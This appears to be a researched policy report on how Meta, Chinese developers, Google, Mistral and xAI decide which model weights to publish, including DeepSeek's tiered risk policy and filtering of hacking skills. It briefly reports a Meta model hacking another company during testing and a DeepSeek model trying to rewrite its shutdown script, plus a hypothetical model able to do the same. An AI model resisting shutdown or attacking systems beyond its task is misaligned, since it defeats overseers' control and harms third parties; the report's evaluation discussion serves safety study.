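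Meta also described its safety testing that day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It had tested Muse Spark before and after adding protections, and it said the results showed strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. It applied the same standards to open, API and closed models. It did not cite biological risk or any test result as its reason for keeping the weights private.

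Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave that reason in a June interview on Bloomberg Tech. telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him as saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, and that several other risks were elevated. By this account, Meta had found risks it could not safely contain in an open release. Wang added that rival developers faced the same problem.

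This account is compatible with Meta's more reassuring one in April. Wang was describing a model in training and the danger of publishing its weights, whereas in April Meta was describing a finished product on its own servers, with filters and monitoring. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a mode that runs several AI agents in parallel, makes the same distinction. Meta rated the risk of that mode "moderate or lower" when people use it within Meta AI. Under Meta's framework, the same model could still be high-risk if its weights were available to download.

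"High" is a level in that framework, though Wang may have used the word loosely. His quoted remarks include no score and no description of what the model could help someone do, so readers cannot tell from them how far Muse Spark exceeded the threshold, or whether the other elevated risks would have stopped a release on their own.

It is also hard to show that Meta had a rule for this case before it made the decision. The framework Meta applied to Muse Spark is dated April 7, the day before the launch. The 2025 version also had a high level, but it covered only models more advanced than any in existence. Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, so the older rules may not have applied to it. Wang's explanation is specific about the type of danger, but Meta gave it about two months after the launch.

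### Glimmer and Zuckerberg's essay

On August 10, Meta began publishing weights again with Muse Glimmer, a small model that could run on a laptop. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that this release would come in the next few weeks.

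Zuckerberg explained the thinking the same day in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, however carefully its makers designed it. Safety, in his view, has to come from many people and institutions having powerful AI and keeping one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, he argued that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their own systems.

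This is an argument for giving many people access to AI, which a developer can do without publishing weights. In the essay, Zuckerberg mostly promised hosted access, through free or cheap personal agents for billions of people. On weights, he said only that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He was similarly careful in a September podcast interview, where he said that not everything Meta does is open source, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

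The argument also works better for hacking than for biology. A defender can use a model to find a flaw in a program and fix it before anyone attacks. Protecting people from a new pathogen is slower, because a vaccine takes time to test and produce even if AI designs it quickly. Zuckerberg discussed biology separately and said it called for more humility, because there were few precedents. He pointed out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. He wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge.

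In Wang's account, by contrast, Meta had stopped a release because of test results, before anyone came to harm. Waiting for harmful examples is workable for a hosted model, but not for weights, which Meta could never recall. Zuckerberg did not mention the biological findings Wang had described two months earlier, or say whether Meta had resolved them.

He did propose a check on his own power, in which Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, which raises doubts about how often the directors would overrule him. Still, the board's role could make it harder for Meta to change its criteria quietly just before a release.

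*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing a few days before the essay appeared. There is no good evidence that the incident affected the release of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg promised the weights after the incident, and Meta still planned to publish them on September 2. The release came 66 days after the promise, longer than "the next few weeks" suggests, but the extra safety training could explain the delay.

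### What had changed by October

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 before publishing the weights of 1.2. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model. In mid-October Meta unveiled Muse Wonder. A few days later it published Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model so far.

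Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each small piece of text, so it runs much faster than its size suggests. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta showed it running on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. A small company or a wealthy hobbyist could therefore run it privately. If Wang's concern about biology was sound in April, Meta needed a good reason to think such a release was safe six months later.

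Meta based the published model on version 1.2 of Muse Spark rather than the version it had launched in April. That change doesn't obviously make publication safer, because Meta had improved Muse Spark's general performance since then, and a more capable model would usually be more useful to an attacker. Meta could have removed dangerous biology from the training data of a later version, but it did not claim to have done so in the October announcement.

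Meta's engineers wrote in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights Meta had not decided to publish. A model learns most of its factual knowledge in the training that produces the base model, so the two probably have similar knowledge of biology. A worry about that knowledge alone would therefore not justify publishing one and withholding the other. Version 1.3 may still be more dangerous because of its later training, for instance if it is better at planning long tasks.

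Meta emphasised that it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training so that the model would resist misuse without the filters that surround Meta's hosted models. Some observers thought this training had damaged the model, because it performed worse than version 1.3. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thought the model was more likely a lightly adjusted version of 1.2, which would mean that the safety training had lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only one point.

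Fine-tuning can undo this kind of training, and Meta expected people to fine-tune the model. On the day of the release, Meta's engineers announced that TorchTitan, a free training tool, already supported Muse Spark Open. A capable attacker could have fine-tuned the model without TorchTitan, so this support probably added little risk.

The most useful evidence would be a worst-case fine-tuning test in biology, which Meta's April framework calls for before Meta releases weights. In the October announcement, Meta said that it had evaluated the model in line with its framework and that the model had met the thresholds for release, but it did not say how the model performed in such a test. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read that report.

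Meta had also renamed the framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta did not state the thresholds in the announcement or say whether it had changed them since April. It also did not say whether the board had approved them, as Zuckerberg had promised in August.

Finally, the competition had improved. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI had released Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August, and Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind both. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that in Meta's own comparison, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test, below Kimi K3's 85, but had the highest score, 89.2, on a test of choosing the right software tools for a task. If these models were also comparable in biology, publishing Muse Spark Open in October would have added less risk than publishing Muse Spark in April. This may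 be the best safety argument for the change of course, but coding scores are weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make weapons, and Meta did not make the argument in its announcement.

### The Muse Spark Open licence

Meta published Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software without paying. A company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months, according to Riley, though Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure.

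Lambert objects that the terms also cover the model's output, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use that output to train other models. This uncertainty fits poorly with Zuckerberg's essay, which defended distillation and "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". The terms also seem less permissive than the Llama 3.1 licence, which expressly allowed developers to improve other models with Llama's output. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

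The revenue limit makes sense if Meta wants a share of what others earn from its model. It is hard to explain as a safety measure, since a large hosting company is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous downloader. Meta had been stricter in July, when it would not offer Muse Spark 1.1 through outside platforms such as OpenRouter (Quartz, 2026). By October, OpenRouter and six other companies were hosting Muse Spark Open.

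### Revenue, rivals and Washington

Meta's growing business in hosted models is the main alternative explanation for the April decision. That business weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that publishing weights did not undercut Meta's revenue. Selected partners could use the model through an API from the start, and in July Meta opened a paid service to other developers at prices Wang called "very aggressive and attractive".

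Meta also had expensive work to protect. It had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company Wang co-founded, and had hired researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta claimed that its new methods could match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). Publishing the weights would have shown competitors the model's size and architecture, though not how Meta had trained it.

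Wang's explanation could still be true, because Meta could have found a real danger and also preferred to sell access. Before the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* described growing speculation that Meta would close most of its models. Meta could already have known about the biological findings by then, since Wang said they came early in training, so the speculation isn't clear evidence of a commercial plan made in advance.

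The poor reception of Llama 4 explains less about Meta's decisions. Critics had alleged that its training data contained benchmark answers, and Meta reorganised its AI work. The reorganisation gave new leaders a chance to change the policy on weights, but it did not favour either releasing or withholding them. A company trying to win back developers has an obvious reason to release weights, and *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried many who had built on Llama. Nolan suggests that Meta's return to open weights in August may have been an attempt to regain momentum.

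Chinese competition explains the release much better than it explains the earlier refusal. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would have outranked the best Western one if Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, were excluded. Zuckerberg wrote in August that American open models should be the best in the world. Meta could pursue that goal with version 1.2 while still selling access to a better model.

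In the essay, Zuckerberg also asked the government to reduce restrictions on training data and to avoid rules that would delay American models, even by a month. He opposed restricting Chinese open-weight models, arguing that the government should make it easier for American ones to compete. Nolan notes that an open-weight policy gives Meta a political argument for government support. This political motive fits the timing of the August announcements, but it's hard to separate from the competitive one, because Zuckerberg's main argument for changing the rules was the Chinese lead.

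The safety explanation is plausible for April, but the October release is easier to explain by competition. Wang named a specific danger, and the framework could justify withholding weights because of it. By October Meta was publishing a later and probably more capable model, and the main protection it described was one that downloaders could remove. Better evidence could change this assessment:

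| Evidence | What would support the safety explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated records from before April | Meta decided to keep the weights private after seeing the biology results | Meta had already decided to do so in order to sell access |
| Biology tests of the April model and Muse Spark Open, both after worst-case fine-tuning | The April model is clearly more dangerous | Muse Spark Open is equally dangerous or more so |
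| The same tests on Chinese open-weight models | They caught up with Muse Spark between April and October | They were already level in April, or were still well behind in October |
| The same tests on Muse Spark 1.3 | It is clearly more dangerous than Muse Spark Open | It is no more dangerous, yet Meta keeps it private |

Some of these results could support different versions of the safety explanation. For example, if Muse Spark Open proved as dangerous as the April model but Chinese rivals had caught up, Meta could defend both decisions on marginal risk, but it would have to accept that its safety training had not solved the problem.

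### Whether Meta has a rule for older models

By October Meta appeared to be keeping its strongest models closed and opening older or smaller ones. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Wang as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but that it wanted to keep offering good open alternatives.

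This describes Meta's usual practice rather than a written rule. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and Wang did not say how far behind a model must be before Meta will publish it. Meta's April framework bases release on risk and does not mention a model's place in Meta's lineup. In the October announcement, Meta also justified the release by its safety thresholds and did not mention the model's age.

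The history of Muse Spark 1.2 also counts against a fixed rule of opening each model once a better one replaces it. Version 1.2 was Meta's most advanced public model when the company promised its weights on August 10, and 1.3 replaced it 23 days later. If Meta had published the weights within three weeks, it would have opened its strongest public model. Meta may have known that 1.3 was nearly ready and timed the promise accordingly. But under such a rule, the arrival of Muse Wonder would have made 1.3 eligible as well, and in October Meta published only the version based on 1.2.

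## How do Chinese developers decide which weights to publish?

While Meta was keeping its best model closed, several Chinese developers were publishing the weights of their flagships. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Z.AI and Alibaba followed in August with GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Other Chinese companies chose differently. Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Outsiders must infer the reasons for most of these decisions from interviews and press reports. The most detailed written rules date from the end of 2026.

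### Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot

Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models, but until August 2026 it kept the Max models, the top of the range, closed. It sold access to Qwen 3 Max through an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an internal dispute over this in January 2026. The technical team wanted to publish weights in full, while managers were more concerned with income from the API. Neither side's reported argument was about safety. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business.

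These are second-hand accounts of a private disagreement, so they can't establish why Alibaba published the weights of a Max model seven months later. Competition may have contributed. Kimi K3 had come out a few weeks earlier, and customers who could download a strong rival model had less reason to pay for a closed Qwen model.

Z.AI changed its policy earlier and explained the change more openly. It kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that DeepSeek's release of R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from an API. Li also said that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company. If they have the weights, they can run the model on their own machines without sending Z.AI any data. American developers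 have much less need to win trust this way, which may help explain why Chinese companies publish models as strong as those American companies keep private.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day of its announcement, K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking of models for website coding. Moonshot uploaded the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule, so nothing in the eleven days of hosted use had led it to delay the release.

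Moonshot can still earn money after publishing K3's weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company can keep selling subscriptions and API access. Moonshot also tightened the licence for K3, which can protect those sales from companies that host the same model.

A senior engineer at Z.AI, whom Cheung and Wang interviewed in July, gave one safety argument for publishing such large models. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the one country with enough, the United States, already has stronger models. This is reasonable for hobbyists, but an attacker may need only one running copy to break into a hospital's network, and can rent the processors or use a company that hosts the model. The argument is also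 about China's security, and people in other countries may face attackers whom the Chinese government has little reason to worry about.

### Removing hacking skills before release

A developer can try to make a dangerous model less dangerous and then publish it, rather than withhold it. In the second half of 2026, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all adopted this approach to the risk of hacking.

Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the filtering. Tencent filtered offensive security material out of the training data for its Hy4 model. In December, the Chinese news site Guancha reported that Alibaba and Tencent had announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of publishing weights (观察者网, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

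Moonshot's filtered model failed on 19.0% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%, but it still solved about nine tasks for every ten that the unfiltered model solved. An attacker who can try several targets, or try the same one repeatedly, would lose little from the filtering. Moonshot used its own test, so the scores can't be compared with those of other developers' models.

For published weights, it matters more whether someone can restore the missing ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, and then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. This result is the evidence for the tenfold advantage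 over later defences that Bengio and colleagues cite. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

This result may not apply to Kimi or Hy4, for two reasons. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may infer more from what remains in its training data. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were also less encouraging, because a model trained on about twice as much biology data did no better on biology questions.

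The second reason is that hacking depends less on rare facts. Much of the danger in biology comes from specialised knowledge that a developer can identify and delete. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs in ordinary software already has most of the skill it needs to exploit them, and no developer wants to remove that skill. Z.AI's experience supports this. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the company said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main collection of text. Filtering that collection would not necessarily have prevented this.

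A more informative test would be to fine-tune the filtered Kimi model on hacking tasks and see how close it came to 90.5%. If a week of training took it to 89%, the filter would delay a competent attacker by about a week. If it stayed near 81% after months of work, the filter would be much more useful, though the remaining ability might still be dangerous.

Filtering also becomes a criterion for release only if the developer says how much is enough. A developer that promises to reduce a model's hacking ability could keep that promise and publish the model after any reduction, however small. To give outsiders something to check, Moonshot would have to name a score above which it would keep the weights private.

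### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek came closer to stating such a condition on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency section of its website. DeepSeek began the summary by restating its commitment to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders examine a model's behaviour, and let users keep control of their data.

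DeepSeek distributes models in two ways, as downloads, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, and through its website and API. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each now needs its own approval, so permission to host a model does not carry over to its weights. Before either kind of release, DeepSeek tests the model in four areas:

| Area | What DeepSeek is looking for |
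|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Ability to carry out large-scale attacks |
| Chemical and biological risk | Help with designing, developing, obtaining, releasing or using a weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Persuasion or deception that could sway large numbers of people, or a few very powerful ones |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model |

In the last area, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) lists self-copying, self-improvement, deception, seeking power, resisting changes to an AI system's goals, and building other AI systems without human direction.

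In each area, the testers ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu explains that DeepSeek considers inclination important because it distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. That distinction is useful for a hosted model but much less reassuring for one that users can download and retrain.

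**Testing without hosted safeguards.** DeepSeek's hosted filters do not come with the weights, so it tests models intended for download again with the filters off. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results came out on November 25. ChinaTechNews reports that in a Concordia test published about then, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

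Accounts of the policy differ on which models must take this test. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists it as an extra condition for the middle tier, while 观察者网, 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) apply it to every model DeepSeek plans to publish. The second reading makes more sense, because DeepSeek needs to know what a model can do without filters before it can put the model in the right tier.

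Turning off the filters does not remove the model's trained tendency to refuse, so a dangerous model could get a low score by refusing. The test is therefore less demanding than the worst-case fine-tuning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

DeepSeek chooses a model's tier by comparing it with the strongest models anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled service. It compares them separately in each area and ignores the model's general ranking, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best in the world at one dangerous task.

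| Tier | Ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict protections, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

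DeepSeek took its red lines from the general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, now in its second version. The red lines do not depend on what rivals have released. Guancha (观察者网) reports that there are five kinds across the four areas, and that DeepSeek defines them by where someone uses the model, which actor poses the threat, and what the model enables that actor to do.

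DeepSeek then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It also records how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much the model adds to existing risk, and how much risk has built up over time.

At L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer protections that still work after release. That would favour filtering the training data over adding refusals, and either of those over a filter that runs on a server. At L3, it cannot publish the weights unless the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin it has recorded internally. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

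A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or above. Its seven or more members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Most members have an interest in releasing models, though ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases.

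The policy's largest weakness is that outsiders could not easily tell whether DeepSeek had followed it. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. It has promised to state in each model card that it assessed the model under the policy, with a summary of the results and its reasons for release, but it has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 margin. Readers might therefore learn that a model had a safety margin but not how large it was.

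Even so, DeepSeek has promised something more specific than to be careful. If it published a model that clearly matched the best closed models at hacking, with no sign of a red-line analysis in the model card, anyone could see that something had gone wrong.

### One model in four areas

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, adopts DeepSeek's rules and wants to publish a model called Plover. Larkfield turns off the hosted filters and scores each model out of 100 for dangerous ability in each area.

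| Area | Plover | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Plover's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 71 | 64 | 83 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risk | 38 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 52 | 57 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 41 | 41 | 60 | L2 |

Plover's average is 52, far below the 67.5 of the best closed models, so an overall ranking would have hidden its strength in manipulation.

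In chemistry and biology, Plover is weaker than a model that people can already download. Larkfield completes its usual safety assessment and needs no red-line analysis.

Plover scores seven points higher than the best open-weight model in hacking. Larkfield trains a new version without the material on exploiting software, and the score falls to 66. The tier stays the same because the score is still above 64, but the filtering counts as a protection that works after release. Larkfield gives the model to a few security companies first, and the committee must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

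Plover only ties with the best open-weight model on loss of control, but that is enough for L2. The testers find that it can edit the script that would shut it down but almost never tries to. Larkfield may count the rarity of these attempts in Plover's favour, but it should not count for much, because a user could train the published model to try more often.

Manipulation is the hardest case. Suppose Larkfield's red line is a model that lets a small group with rented computers run a campaign that could decide a national election. Its analysts find that Plover writes very persuasive messages but can't manage thousands of fake accounts for weeks without expert supervision. They record this gap as the safety margin, and the committee may approve the release. If they had found that the group needed only one part-time expert, the committee would have to judge whether the margin was still large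 enough, because the policy sets no numerical threshold.

The strictest result governs the whole release, because Larkfield can't publish weights that include Plover's chemistry abilities but leave out its persuasion abilities. If the committee refuses, Larkfield can seek separate approval to host the model with filters that block mass-produced propaganda. It could also wait, since Plover's tier might drop if a stronger rival appears.

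### The policy disappears from DeepSeek's website

On December 4, the day after publication, 观察者网 reported that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website and showed pictures of the page before and after the removal. It described the contents using copies that other people had saved, and gave no reason for the removal.

DeepSeek might have removed the policy to correct a mistake, to respond to the many developers who had taken it as a sign that the company would stop publishing weights, or because it had second thoughts about the rules. A later ChinaTechNews article still described the policy as current and did not mention the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek considers itself bound by the December 3 text. People can use the saved copies to compare that text with any version that replaces it.

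### What Beijing wants from open weights

The Chinese government has encouraged developers to publish. On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though The Wire China notes that he also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech.

Cheung and Wang attribute this support to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. The government also hopes to gain influence, since countries that build on Chinese models may adopt Chinese technical standards.

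National security can also be a reason to publish weights, for a government that fears losing access to foreign technology. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model on secret data without an internet connection, and no foreign company can cut it off. Western commentators tend to treat national security as a reason to withhold weights.

Some Chinese scholars also consider open release dangerous enough to need government limits. At a meeting convened in May by the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to ban the release of any weights that could help someone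 make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. If applied strictly, Huang's rule would block the release of almost every strong coding model, since finding flaws is part of programming.

These proposals are not law, but by late July the state broadcaster was using an online commentary account to explain the idea of tiers to the public. Citing Reuters, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had also begun private talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

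### The draft export controls

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The proposal would ban exports of technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws, EconoTimes reports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would also cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

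Under the draft, a company would be exporting any restricted technology in a model if it sent the model abroad to be run locally, but not if it let foreigners use the model through an API or website. Hosted access is therefore the legally simpler choice for a Chinese developer, even though foreign customers may trust downloads more.

The ministries would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases, which would protect models such as Kimi K3 that people have downloaded. The exemption may not cover a new model's first release, because the technology is not public until then. The commerce ministry promised simplified licences for open-source exports, which suggests that some first releases would need permission. The need for permission would depend largely on whether officials treated a general model that is good at finding flaws as restricted technology.

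Concordia AI called the controls "not the end of open weight" in the title of its October briefing, and the exemption supports that view. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft, and exporters had to register certain transfers in the meantime.

The draft suggests another possible reason for the filtering at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba. A model that is worse at exploiting software is safer to publish, but it may also be less likely to need an export licence. Each company could have both motives, and the timing fits both.

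### How much the government constrains developers

Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* argues that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights whenever it wants, so officials must not have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This is a fair inference about what officials tolerated, but it does not show that they examined the models closely or would accept stronger ones.

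The Chinese government may not need a new law to intervene. *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears) argues that Beijing would have to add little to its existing compliance rules to control a model with exceptional hacking ability. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) had already warned that state support for open weights was not guaranteed to continue. A developer that plans its business around publishing its best model therefore takes a political risk as well as a commercial one.

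So far, however, the government has left most of the choice to companies. ByteDance kept its models closed, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, and Alibaba switched from one policy to the other within months. All three operated under the same government and received the same encouragement, so their differences must come mainly from their own judgements about income, reputation and risk.

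## Where do cost, competition and law draw the line?

Google, Mistral and xAI publish the weights of some language models and keep others private, and the reasons they give have little to do with dangerous test results. Google has one family of open models and one of closed models. xAI promised to publish each model's weights once a newer model had replaced it. Mistral, a French developer, has switched back and forth between publishing weights and withholding them.

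### Google's Gemma and Gemini

Google sells access to its Gemini models and gives away a family of smaller models called Gemma. The largest Gemma model grew from 7 billion weights in February 2024 to 27 billion that June. It has barely grown since, reaching 31 billion in April 2026.

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) compares the largest Gemma 4 model with the largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025. The newer model scored 89.2% in competition mathematics, up from 20.8%, and 80.0% on programming problems, up from 29.1%. In simulated customer service, where the model has to operate a shop's software, it scored 86.4%, up from 6.6%.

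Part of Gemma 4's gain over Gemma 3 comes from a new mode in which it reasons at length before answering. VentureBeat notes that Gemma 3's mathematics and programming scores came without such reasoning. But anyone who downloads Gemma 4 gets the new mode. If Google has been relying on small size to keep its open models weak, it has not worked, because even the smallest Gemma 4 model, which fits on a phone, roughly matches the largest Gemma 3.

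Google argues in the technical report that openness can spread the benefits of AI, but that developers must keep weighing those benefits against the risk of malicious use. It says it shares models only when "confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". This criterion is vague because Google names no result that would rule out a release. The report gives no reason for keeping Gemini private.

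Google's other explanations concern customers. It switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4 after feedback from developers, and in its *Gemma 4* announcement it promised them full control over their data and models. On its *Gemma 4* page, Google DeepMind presents the small versions as models for phones and the larger ones as models for consumer graphics processors. A company that wants its open models to run on such devices will keep them small whether or not it worries about misuse.

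Google says Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. The technical report gives results for content such as hate speech, harassment and instructions for harmful acts. Google tested the models without external filters and found few violations of its policies. It also says it followed its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers catastrophic risks. However, the report includes no scores for biology, chemistry or hacking and describes no worst-case fine-tuning test.

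OpenAI had run such a test on gpt-oss eight months before Gemma 4 came out. The Decoder published results from Artificial Analysis in which a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights scored 79.2% on difficult science questions, against 76.2% for gpt-oss-120b. A Qwen model with 9 billion weights scored 80.6%, so Gemma 4 may have added little to what people could already download. Google did not make that argument in its report, though it could have done so with evidence from biology tests.

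### Mistral's large models

Mistral has alternated more often than any other developer discussed so far:

| Date | Model | Could anyone download the weights? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | No | Commercial |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Yes | Research and non-commercial use only, unless the user buys a licence |
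| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Commercial |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

Mistral kept the weights of Medium 3 private, then seven months later published a model with 675 billion weights that it called its most capable to date, so neither size nor ability explains the sequence. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) says that publishing the models helps developers and "puts AI in people's hands", but that reason would have applied equally to Medium 3.

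Mistral's terms for Medium 3 suggest a commercial motive for withholding the weights. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Medium is the new large* that customers could run the closed model on their own machines with as few as four graphics processors. So Mistral was willing to let the model leave its servers, as long as the recipient had a contract. A contract makes misuse easier to punish, so this arrangement is also compatible with some concern about safety, but it mainly protects income. Mistral was selling Medium 3 at $0.40 per million input tokens when OpenAI charged $2.50 for GPT-4o.

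### Musk's promises about Grok

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said xAI's general approach was to publish the previous version once the next one was fully out. He expected to publish Grok 2 within a few months, when Grok 3 was "mature and stable". This criterion depends on a model's age and the state of its successor, not on how dangerous the model is.

xAI's rule of publishing older generations was new. TechBriefly (2026) cites Grok 1 as an earlier example, but xAI released those weights in March 2024, eleven days before it announced the model's successor, Grok 1.5.

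| Date of the promise | What Musk promised | Promised date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11, 2024 | To publish Grok | That week | xAI published Grok 1 on March 17 |
| February 2025 | To publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable | Within a few months | xAI published Grok 2 on August 23, 2025 |
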